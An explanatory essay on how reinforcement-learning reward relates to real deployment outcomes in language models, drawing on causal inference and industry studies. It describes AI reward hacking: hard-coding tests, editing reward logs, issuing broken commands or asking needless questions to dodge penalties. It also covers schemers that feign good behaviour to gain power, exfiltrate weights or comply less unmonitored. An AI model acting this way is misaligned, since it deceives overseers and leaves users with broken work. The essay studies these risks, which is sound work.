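# Does the expected reward of a learned behaviour indicate its causal effect in deployment?

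## The question: reward in training and effects in deployment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a grader gives the result a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reinforcement learning late in training to make models more helpful in conversation and better at mathematics, programming and long tasks on a computer.

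A model trained this way has many learned behaviours, which are recognisable kinds of action such as checking a sum twice or asking the user a question before starting. Each behaviour has an expected reward, which is the average training reward on the occasions when it occurred. People deciding whether to release or rely on a model usually want to know instead what the behaviour will cause once the model is in use. A high expected reward does not establish this, because the behaviour may have occurred mostly on easy tasks, where any approach would have scored well. It may also disappear outside training, or appear in situations that training did not cover. Even if it persists, the way it earned reward may leave users worse off.

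### How reward changes behaviour

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the idea with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, the possible actions are to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, turning the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one earns more reward than the alternatives, and the policy shifts toward those actions. The thermostat does not control how fast the room heats and cools.

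For a language model, the policy is the model itself. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats it as a function that takes a prompt and returns a probability for every complete response. Lambert lists other differences from the thermostat. Training starts from a model that has already learned from a large body of text, so the initial policy is far from random. The grader usually scores a whole response rather than each step. The prompts come from a fixed collection, so one response does not determine the next prompt. The grader may be a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or a program that checks whether an answer is right.

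In one common arrangement, a round of training goes as follows. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the grader scores each. The algorithm subtracts the average score from each attempt's score, then changes the model's weights (the numbers that fix its output) so that attempts above the average become more probable and attempts below it less so. If four attempts out of ten pass and a pass is worth 1, the average is 0.4. Each passing attempt then counts for +0.6 and each failing one for −0.4. Repeated over many tasks, these small changes push up the expected reward of the whole policy:

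J(π) = the average, over prompts x, of Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y),

where π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, r(x, y) is its reward, and the sum runs over all possible responses. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains as a guard against exploited rewards and damaged language. Nothing in the calculation depends on why an attempt passed.

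During training, a model's weights change in response to reward. During deployment, people use the model, and in the simplest case its weights stay fixed and nobody computes a reward. Users choose the prompts, and the model's responses have consequences instead of being graded. Some of those consequences appear months later or never become known to the developer. In practice the two periods are not always separate, because developers test a model before release and then train it further, and a company may keep training a model that is already in use. Even so, the evidence about reward comes from training, while most of the outcomes that matter occur in deployment.

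### A coding agent and its tests

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) says that researchers widely regard the pass/fail result of a test suite as the most reliable reward for training such agents. This reward's main practical advantage is that automated pipelines can build and run the tests in bulk. A program takes a past fix from a software project, separates it from the tests that came with it, and returns the code to its broken state. The agent then has to fix the code, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not.

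Suppose the agent can approach a task in three ways. In an ordinary attempt, it makes the first change that looks plausible. In a real fix, it traces the fault to its cause before changing anything. In special-casing, it writes code that works for the tests and little else. For example, if the task is to write a function that reads dates, and the tests try twelve dates, the special-cased function lists those twelve dates with their answers and fails on most others. The figures below are invented, and they show the average results if the agent used a single approach for every task, with the same set of tasks for each approach.

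| Behaviour | Passes the tests | Serves the user | Effect on reward | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempt | 40% | 40% | (comparison) | (comparison) |
| Real fix | 70% | 70% | +30 points | +30 points |
| Special-casing | 95% | 5% | +55 points | −35 points |

Special-casing earns the most reward of the three, and its advantage over an ordinary attempt is nearly twice that of a real fix, but it is the worst of the three for the user. The test result is a proxy reward, a quantity that the developer can measure and uses in place of the intended outcome. Here the intended outcome is code that does what the user asked for.

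The table assumes that the tests grade honest work correctly, but real test suites err in both directions. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes false positives, where wrong code passes, from false negatives, where correct code fails, and treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive. Reward hacking means earning the proxy reward in a way that defeats the intended outcome, and special-casing is a clear example. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) scores any way of passing the tests without solving the task as a hack, including hardcoding them.

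The percentages are invented, but the behaviour is fairly common. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, writes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that modern agents often hard-code solutions to the tests that check their work. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how often agents pass visible tests with how often they pass hidden ones. The gap grows as tasks become more complex, and in some cases the agents had stored the visible tests in lookup tables, much like the list of twelve dates.

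### Observing a behaviour and bringing it about

A training log records what happened when the agent chose for itself how to handle each task, which can be very different from the figures in the table. The expected reward of a behaviour B is E[R | B], the average reward R on the occasions when B occurred. E[R | do(B)] is the average reward that would follow if somebody made B occur on every task, whatever the agent would otherwise have done. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains "do" as replacing the rule that normally determines whether B happens with a fixed value, while leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

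Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which expected reward and causal effect rank two treatments in opposite orders. Physicians at a clinic give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. Treatment 0 is better, but age matters more, and none of the oldest patients recover on either treatment. When the difference between the treatments is set to 20 percentage points, the clinic's records show 25% of patients recovering on treatment 1 and none on treatment 0. Yet 40% of patients would recover if they all received treatment 0, and only 20% if they all received treatment 1. A learner that chose treatment 1 for its better record would therefore achieve half the recovery rate of treatment 0.

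Statisticians call this confounding, which *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) defines as the discrepancy between the observed quantity and the one with "do" in it. For the coding agent, task difficulty can confound the comparison as age did. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. A real fix passes on 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, while an ordinary attempt passes on 60% and 20%. The averages are 70% and 40%, as in the table, and a real fix adds 30 points on either kind of task. If the agent makes real fixes only on easy tasks and ordinary attempts only on hard ones, the pass rates in the log will be 90% for real fixes and 20% for ordinary attempts. That is a difference of 70 points, although the effect of a real fix is 30.

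An experiment can recover the right figure. The developer assigns tasks to two groups at random, has the agent make a real fix in one group and an ordinary attempt in the other, and compares the pass rates. Difficulty then balances out between the groups. (There is a practical worry that a real fix made on instruction may differ from one that the agent would have made unprompted, in which case the experiment measures the effect of something slightly different.)

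The size of an effect also depends on what the behaviour is compared with. Compared with a real fix, special-casing adds only 25 points of reward instead of 55, and it leaves the user 65 points worse off instead of 35. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) compares an action with what would normally have happened. When the effect is measured in reward, this difference is called the advantage. The coding example simplifies this by treating the ordinary attempt as the normal case.

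With Y standing for the deployment outcome, here 1 if the user gets working code and 0 if not, there are four quantities to keep apart:

- The behaviour's expected reward is E[R | B]. For special-casing it is 95%, provided that the agent special-cases on a typical mix of tasks.
- Its causal effect on reward is E[R | do(B)] minus the average reward when the agent does the ordinary thing. For special-casing this is +55 points.
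- Its influence on what the deployed model does is the extent to which the model's actions in use would differ if training had not instilled the behaviour.
- Its causal effect on deployment outcomes is E[Y | do(B)] minus the average outcome when the agent does the ordinary thing, with both averages taken over the tasks that users bring. For special-casing this is −35 points.

A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that affects its actions, and its influence is how much those actions would change without it. Strictly, influence belongs to the pattern rather than to the behaviour it produces. The distinction matters because quite different patterns can produce the same behaviour in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The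 coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward on the training levels, but they lead to different places once the coin is moved.

The same could be true of special-casing. It might come from a narrow habit of copying expected answers out of any test file in view, or from a broader disposition to make work look finished. The narrow habit has no effect when a user supplies no tests, but the broader disposition could still lead the model to report success on an analysis it never ran. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that near-identical behaviour in training can be followed by radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated the behaviour.

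### From one act to the whole of training

An effect of −35 points describes a single occasion. How much harm special-casing does in total depends also on how often it happens. As a rule of thumb, a behaviour's contribution to a change in outcomes is

(change in how often the behaviour occurs) × (its average effect when it occurs).

Suppose the agent begins with real fixes on 10% of tasks, special-casing on 2% and ordinary attempts on the rest. Its overall pass rate is about 44%. On average, a special-cased attempt scores 51 points above that rate and a real fix scores 26 points above it, so each update reinforces a typical special-cased attempt about twice as strongly as a real fix. Suppose also that training raises special-casing to 30% of tasks, replacing only ordinary attempts, and that users' tasks resemble the training tasks.

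| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts | 88% | 60% |
| Real fixes | 10% | 10% |
| Special-casing | 2% | 30% |
| Tasks that pass the tests | 44.1% | 59.5% |
| Users who get working code | 42.3% | 32.5% |

Special-casing has become 28 percentage points more frequent. Multiplying this increase by the behaviour's effect on reward, +55 points, gives a 15.4-point rise in the pass rate. Multiplying it by the effect on users gives a 9.8-point fall in the share with working code, or about ten fewer users in a hundred. A developer who watched only the pass rate would think the training run had succeeded. When special-casing occurred at its original rate of 2%, the same effect per case reduced the number of users with working code by less than one in a hundred.

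Good behaviours count towards the total in the same way. To make up for the loss, real fixes would have to rise from 10% of tasks to about 43%. The pass rate would then have risen by 25 points overall, but users would be almost exactly as well off as before. So a large gain in reward can leave the total outcome almost unchanged, even when part of the gain comes from a helpful behaviour.

The rule has an exact version for reward. The performance difference lemma, which *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) proves in a general form, gives the difference in expected reward between two policies. This difference is the change in each action's probability times that action's advantage under the old policy, summed over actions and averaged over the situations that arise. For deployment outcomes the rule is only approximate, mainly because both of its factors can differ from the figures a developer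 has.

The relevant effect is the average over the occasions on which the behaviour newly occurs, and those may be unusual. If the agent special-cases only on tasks so hard that an ordinary attempt would have served one user in ten, special-casing lowers the share of users served on those tasks by 5 points instead of 35, and the total loss shrinks from ten users in a hundred to between one and two. The behaviour's frequency can also differ between training and deployment. If only a fifth of users' tasks come with visible tests, and the agent special-cases nowhere else, the rise in deployment is under 6 points and the loss is about two users in a hundred. The training frequency can also lead to an underestimate, if the disposition behind special-casing shows up in work that has no tests.

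A developer who finds special-casing in a training run will try to stop it. Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that reward hacking is very hard to remove when the amount of reinforcement learning is very large, and they expect it to get harder as models become more capable. Some reward hacking is likely to reach deployment, so it is useful to know what its reward does and does not indicate.

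### Four views and four points of dispute

Researchers have taken at least four views of what a high expected reward shows:

- Reward is a usable guide to good outcomes, so long as developers tie it to results that matter to users.
- Reward predicts which cognitive patterns gain influence, whether or not their effects are good; in the simple form that *Physics of RL* gives, a pattern that correlates with high reward grows in the course of training.
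- Reward strengthens the reasoning that led to an action, so the same action can leave different dispositions behind it.
- Reward is a proxy, and enough optimisation can separate it from the purpose that it stands for.

The disagreements between these views come down to four questions:

- Does expected reward measure what a behaviour contributes to reward, or does it also reflect the tasks on which the behaviour happens to occur?
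- Does an effect on the proxy imply an effect on the intended outcome, a problem that medical statisticians know from surrogates, the early or cheap measures that stand in for later or costlier ones?
- Can two models that earn equal reward in training behave differently in deployment?
- When developers have measured both, have gains in reward appeared as gains for the people who use the model?

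## The view that reward is a usable guide when it is tied to real outcomes

The coding agent's reward came from a test suite, not from what happened to users. An obvious remedy is to base the reward on later events. If the agent earned its reward only when the code still worked in the user's project a month later, special-casing would lower the agent's reward as well as harm the user. People who hold this view agree that many training rewards are bad guides, but they blame the choice of reward and think developers can choose better.

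### Reward from consequences

The view draws partly on "Reward is Enough", a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton. Its central hypothesis, which Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) quote in *Scalar reward is not enough*, is roughly that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. This hypothesis is about how capable agents could arise. It does not settle what a rewarded behaviour will do in deployment, because an agent could become very capable by maximising reward and still do a lot of harm.

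Two of the four, Silver and Sutton, came closer to that question later in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert scores an action before anyone knows the outcome. An expert can grade a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who has eaten the cake knows more. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, partly because an agent can then discover good strategies that the expert would have marked down. Their list of possible signals includes exam results, sales, energy consumption and likes.

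Silver and Sutton concede that a single signal would make a poor goal for a general assistant. They propose a reward function that combines signals to suit the user's aim and changes as the user reports being satisfied or not. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Developers could then correct a bad reward by trial and error, much as people revise targets when they see others gaming them, though Silver and Sutton say that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make them care about human welfare.

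Basing reward on measured outcomes removes the grader's errors in predicting them, but confounding remains, because replies followed by a good outcome are rewarded even if they did not cause it.

### Clicks and sales

Advertising offers an unusually clean way round this. Facebook advertisers can ask a language model to rewrite their ad text, and Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta trained that model on clicks. Many advertisers had already run several human-written texts for one ad, with the same image, title and target audience. The researchers paired these texts and labelled the one with the higher click rate as better. They then trained a reward model, a model that scores outputs during training, on the pairs. Since only the text differed within a pair, a difference in clicks was fairly good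 evidence of what the text had done. (It was not quite an experiment, because Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform well.)

In the deployment test, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new model or an older one that had learned only to imitate good ads. Over ten weeks, the new model raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% (p = 0.03). The training reward had correctly indicated the direction of the effect, at least for clicks. Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to give a steady signal.

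*SalesLoop* (2026) gets nearer to the final outcome, with a system that ranks sales leads and learns from sales results. In a 160-day randomised test in two Chinese provinces, staff who used it converted 4.7% and 8.7% more leads than their colleagues, although the smaller gain was barely statistically significant. The search suggestions in *AIGQ* (2026) increased orders by about 10% over thirty days on the home page of the shopping site Taobao, but that test compared whole systems, so it did not isolate the effect of the daily reinforcement learning updates. A separate ten-day test of those updates found a rise in click rates.

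*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds few real production results, since many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on old data. The successes mostly involve narrow components with good measurement, and companies have more reason to publish successes than failures. Still, these successes support the view where one would expect it to hold, which is when the outcome arrives soon, can be counted, and is what the developer wants.

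### Meta's Love reactions

A conversation has no equivalent of a sale, but users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on these hearts, which comes close to directly testing Silver and Sutton's proposal.

Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers collected a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, so that the reward model would have enough of them to learn from. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and a label for whether the reply got a heart. They trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 model on these examples to estimate the probability of a heart, which they call P[Love]. They then tested it on 5,000 later conversations.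 When they compared a reply that got a heart with one that didn't, P[Love] was higher for the first about 85% of the time. P[Love] correlated only weakly with reply length (0.10), so it was not simply measuring length.

Next they checked whether P[Love] could forecast what users would do. They had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged each version's scores. They then compared these averages with how much the rate of hearts had changed when Meta tried each version on live users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would put all ten versions on a straight line. Because every version answered the same prompts, none could score well by happening to get easier conversations, which was the problem with the coding agent's training log. This is probably the best piece of evidence that a score computed before release can predict an effect after it.

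The researchers then used P[Love] as a reward. They trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on P[Love]. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
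| Hearts from live users | (comparison) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. That result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of just under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although Meta randomised users, who may each send many prompts.

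### What the hearts leave open

The correlation of 0.95 came from versions not trained to raise P[Love]. Training on a score favours replies that the score overrates as well as those it rates correctly, so the relationship can weaken once the score becomes the target. The theory of proxy optimisation puts bounds on how much it can weaken. In the live test the relationship mostly held, with average P[Love] rising by 18% and 33% and hearts by 10% and 28%. This result is reassuring about that amount of training but is weak evidence about ten times as much.

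It is also unclear whether increasing the share of hearts makes people more likely to keep using the chatbot. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. A share of hearts that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, after adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts a person sent. But hearts were not randomised, and people who already like the chatbot will tend both to give hearts and to come back. The published results of the live test cover hearts but not retention. Multiplying the test's effect on hearts by the association between hearts and retention can't reliably estimate the effect on retention, because of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves an early measure but worsens the later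 outcome that the measure normally predicts.

The other scores got worse. Helpfulness fell by 0.07 in the moderate version and 0.25 in the aggressive one. Han and colleagues give these as falls of 4% and 16%, but the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the percentages mean little. Under the standard model of paired comparisons behind the scale, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators choose the better answer about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable loss but not a drastic one. Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and no further in the aggressive one. A defender of grounded rewards could answer that the helpfulness score is itself a prejudgement, built from annotators' choices, and that users may know better. The live test does not show whether the annotators or the users are right. However, P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual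 ones, and the biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so the hearts seem to have measured warmth more than usefulness.

The trained models also began closing conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one exchange a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye each time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received a heart, because people tend to give hearts when a pleasant conversation is ending. So "bye" had a high expected reward, but much of it came from when the word was usually said. In the middle of a conversation, the same word may bring no reward and annoy the user. This is the same kind of confounding as in the clinic's records, except that here the reward model learned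 the confounded association and training then optimised for it.

### Two replies

Han and colleagues respond by balancing objectives. They tried several weights and judged the moderate version a healthy compromise, with more hearts, a small loss of helpfulness and no repetitive farewells. They would also use P[Love] to screen new versions before release, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. They describe removing reward hacking completely as an open problem.

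When a developer adds several goals together with fixed weights, there can be good compromises that no choice of weights will select. This was one of Vamplew and colleagues' complaints about "Reward is Enough". For future work, Han and colleagues suggest counting P[Love] only where the helpfulness score is already high. That would allow "bye" at the natural end of a conversation and penalise it elsewhere. But the developer's own judgement of helpfulness would then determine when the users' hearts count, so the reward would no longer come purely from consequences.

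The company behind the coding tool Cursor relies more on fixing the reward during training. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe training its coding model, Composer, on the responses of live users, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a randomised test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Reward hacking appeared here too. At first the company discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written.

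Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are riskier in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object. This is a fair point about hacks that users can see, but it is weaker for the others. A date-reading function that handles only the twelve dates a user tries will stay in the codebase, and count as a success, until somebody enters a different date. The reward had also encouraged the clarifying questions, which the company discovered by monitoring how often the model edited code.

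### CharacterFlywheel

Meta's most extensive published attempt to guide a model's development by real use concerns the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen generations of the underlying model, all starting from Llama 3.1. The first seven preceded the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight went to users between then and April 2025. In each cycle the team collected recent conversations, trained new reward models, trained the chatbot against them, and compared the result with the current version in a seven-day randomised test.

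The main reward came from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies, rather than from users' behaviour. The team also built models of user signals such as hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, but decided against using them as direct rewards. Their reasons seem to apply to the Love study too. Users tend to skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over questions. They react at the end of conversations, where flattery is common, and Nie and colleagues link this bias to the sycophancy OpenAI had to correct in ChatGPT. Some kinds of conversation attract more positive reactions than others, so a reward model can predict reactions well from the kind of conversation alone, regardless of the reply's quality. Users' feelings about earlier turns also affect the score for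 the latest one. The team kept two of the signals, continuing and thumbs-up, only to help select training examples.

So CharacterFlywheel supports a modified form of the view, in which the reward comes from human judgement and frequent experiments check it against what users do. Seven of the eight deployed versions improved engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which is the average share of periods in the test week in which a person used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which is the average amount of use among people who used them at all.

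Changes in depth can mislead, because a new model can change who counts as a user. Suppose 100 people talk to the characters for an hour a week, and a better model draws in 20 more who talk for ten minutes each. Depth falls from 60 minutes to about 52, although nobody talks less. A model that drove away casual users would raise depth. In the best versions, breadth and depth both rose, so use very likely did increase. It is harder to say how much of the increase came from the reward, because successive versions also changed in other ways. For example, the ability to produce images on request added 1.7% to breadth by itself.

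Version 12 was the exception. Before release, the team measures a new version's win rate, which is how often the reward model scores its reply above the old version's reply to the same prompt. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50–65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on prompts from public users, the highest of any deployed version, yet its breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and its depth fell by 2.9%. Its win rate of only 43.7% on prompts from Meta's internal testers had been a warning sign. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model into producing replies that the reward model could not score reliably.

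The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two sets of prompts, as a sign of overfitting, and aims for about 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and engagement recovered. The evidence for the exact threshold is thin because it rests on one failure, and the team also changed its annotation guidelines and data after version 12 to curb a surge in emojis. It seems safer to conclude that a higher reward went with more engagement up to a point, beyond which it was a bad sign.

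Other precautions address how quickly the reward model goes out of date. One trained on data up to late September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats from the October batch with 50.3% accuracy, no better than chance, while a retrained one got 64% right. Fresh prompts also helped. In a randomised comparison, training on conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% more depth than training on conversations with earlier ones. The team also tests on prompts kept out of training and tracks surface features such as length, stock phrases and emojis, in case the reward has started to favour them.

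In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so the reward model could not reward emojis directly. The average number per reply still more than doubled over 120 training steps, from 0.2 to 0.48. They attribute the increase to the model copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

### Engagement and benefit

A randomised test can show that a new version caused people to use the product more during the week of the test. This is a causal effect in deployment, and most training rewards are not backed by evidence this strong. However, increased use does not establish that people were better off.

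When people come back to a chatbot, that is some evidence that they got something from it, since using it takes time and they can stop whenever they like. Some more direct measures of quality also improved. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, and needless refusals on user prompts fell from over 20% to under 5% across the fifteen versions. However, version 7 scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary Llama model of the same size, which matters if users ask the characters for that sort of help.

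But people also come back out of habit or loneliness, or because the last answer did not solve their problem. A user who sends a message within ten minutes may be interested, or may be trying to clear up a misunderstanding. A week is too short to tell a lasting improvement from the effect of novelty, and much too short to show whether a companion character leaves someone with more or fewer friends.

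The two Meta projects used signals from real users that conflict. Hearts rewarded replies that ended a conversation, while a measure of continued use rewards replies that keep it going, even when somebody is chatting late at night. Choosing between these signals requires an outcome that does not depend on use of the product, such as whether the advice worked or how the person is sleeping a few months later. Meta already assigns users to versions at random, so it could follow up with both groups and ask about these outcomes.

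## The view that reward predicts which patterns gain influence

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because the reward model gave farewells high scores, even in conversations where they made no sense. Some researchers start from cases like this and ask what a reward will strengthen inside the model, setting aside whether the reward is a good one. They hope to predict how the model will act in deployment.

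Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research set out this approach in December 2025 in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Mallen describes it as mostly a repackaging of existing ideas. Its central claim is that a trained model will tend to contain the cognitive patterns whose behaviour caused training to select them, allowing for how likely each pattern was to form.

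### Patterns and their influence

A cognitive pattern may be active only in certain situations. Mallen borrows an example from the researcher Alex Turner, in which a pattern triggers a grabbing movement whenever the system detects rubbish near the centre of its view. The coding agent's habit of copying answers from test files would be another.

Mallen calls a pattern a motivation for X if it raises the probability of whichever actions the model predicts will lead to X. The term is a convenient way to predict behaviour and doesn't imply that the network has a separate part for wanting things. A motivation can be as small as one for closing every open bracket.

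To measure a pattern's influence, Mallen suggests removing it, for example by setting some of the model's weights to zero, and seeing how far the probabilities of the model's actions move. In a situation x,

influence = Σ π₋(y | x) · ln( π₋(y | x) / π(y | x) ),

where π is the intact model, π₋ is the model without the pattern, and the sum runs over the possible actions y. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when the removal changes nothing. Suppose that the coding agent special-cases 30% of the time when it can see tests, and 2% of the time once somebody has removed the answer-copying pattern. The pattern's influence in that situation is about 0.28. If only a fifth of users' tasks come with visible tests, and the pattern does nothing elsewhere, its average influence in deployment is about 0.06.

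Mallen offers the formula as an illustration, because zeroing a set of weights may not remove anything meaningful. The formula also leaves out the consequences of the actions. A pattern that raises the chance of deleting a user's files from zero to one in a thousand has an influence of 0.001 by this measure, but the user would care about it far more than about most of the model's habits.

### From an action to influence in deployment

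Mallen then draws a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. The main path is

pattern → actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → "I have influence through deployment".

The "I" in the last step refers to the pattern. One reader took the phrase to mean that the AI was seeking power, and Mallen replied that it only means the pattern still affects what the model does when people use it. Further arrows lead from that step to the deployed model's effects.

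To predict whether a pattern will gain influence, one works out which actions it would favour and then traces how much those actions would cause its influence in deployment to increase. Mallen calls the result the pattern's fitness, by analogy with biology. For a motivation, one can often skip working out the actions. If a competent model is pursuing X, and X depends on the motivation surviving training, one can predict that the model will find some way to make it survive.

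The view that reward predicts influence rests on the assumption that training can identify which pattern was responsible for the reward. In simple algorithms, the update after a high score strengthens the computations that favoured the actions taken in that attempt. Researchers dispute how reliably training assigns credit to the right computation, but it must do so to some extent to improve a model at all.

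A behaviour's effect on users plays no part in determining its reward. In the earlier coding example, special-casing raised reward by 55 points and left users 35 points worse off, but only the 55 points affect how training shapes the agent. So on this view, a high expected reward is evidence that the pattern behind a behaviour will help to shape what the deployed model does. Whether that influence is good or bad depends on what the pattern does in the situations users bring.

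A flawed reward also puts the developer's intended motivation at a disadvantage. An agent that tries to pass only the correct tests will get less reward than one that also passes the faulty tests and does what the reward model scores highly. Mallen thinks the intended motivation might still survive, either alongside a few narrow habits that pick up the missing reward or because training stops well short of maximizing reward.

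### The number in the log file

Suppose the training system computes a reward, uses it to update the agent, and also writes it to a log file. At first the logged number always equals the reward used in the update. Would training favour a pattern that makes the agent seek a high number in the log?

If the agent can't edit the log, its best option is to pass the tests. Passing them raises both the logged number and the real reward, so the log-seeking pattern gains influence just as it would if it sought the real reward. If the agent can edit the log, it may write in a 1 and leave the code broken. The logged number then goes up, but the real reward is zero, so training weakens the pattern. In the coding example, a log-seeker that makes real fixes scores 30 points above an ordinary attempt, while one that edits the log and leaves the code broken scores 40 points below it, so a more capable agent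 could do worse.

Mallen's summary is that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for", with the caution that the correlation must still hold when the model tries to exploit it. Even if the logged number and the reward rose together in the past, being selected must still become more likely when the model raises the logged number by whatever route it prefers. This applies to the model's goals the difference between observing a behaviour and bringing it about.

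An agent with no access to the log during training could become a log-seeker without losing any reward. Its training record would look like that of an agent that wanted to write working code, and the difference might appear only in deployment, when someone gave it wider access to files.

### Three ways to earn the maximum reward

Mallen identifies three kinds of pattern that would earn the maximum reward in the simple graph. All three behave the same way in training. For example, if a test is faulty, all three would make the agent write whatever code passes it.

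Fitness-seekers pursue influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that closely causes it. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines by whether the model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. It is unclear what a reward-seeker would do in deployment if nobody is computing a reward. Mallen thinks it might well keep acting as though it were still in training. A model that stopped seeking reward whenever it believed training was over would sometimes stop by mistake during training and lose reward, so training puts some pressure against stopping, although it may be weak.

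A reward-seeker that carries on in this way could still do harm. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen expects the main near-term problem to be work that is good only where somebody might check it. This would affect AI safety research more than capabilities research, because benchmarks can show whether a model has become more capable. The risk also depends on the scale of the task. A model that expects a reward for fixing one function has little to gain from seizing control of a company's computers, but doing so might be an effective way to score well if the model believed a single reward covered its whole deployment.

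Schemers pursue a consequence of being selected. Mallen's example is a model that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It needs power to make them and has to be deployed to get power, so it earns reward in training in order to be deployed. Once deployed, it would probably try to gain long-term power, which helps with almost any long-term goal. Schemers may end up with slightly less than the maximum influence in deployment, because they would give some up if another route served their goal better, such as copying their own weights out of the company. They might also mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes models that were given traits that lead to scheming. Their tendency to comply less when unmonitored grew during training with a reward that did not favour scheming.

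The last kind is a tailored mixture of motives, which Mallen calls an optimal kludge. One motive might be to pass visible tests, another to flatter the reward model, and another to follow a fixed rule about formatting. Each needs to be associated with high reward only in the situations where it is active. Mallen cites a model that Anthropic researchers built, which pursued reward hacks in coding but behaved well in chat. Depending on its motives, a model with such a mixture could behave in deployment much as it did in training, or one of its motives could become dangerous when a new opportunity appears.

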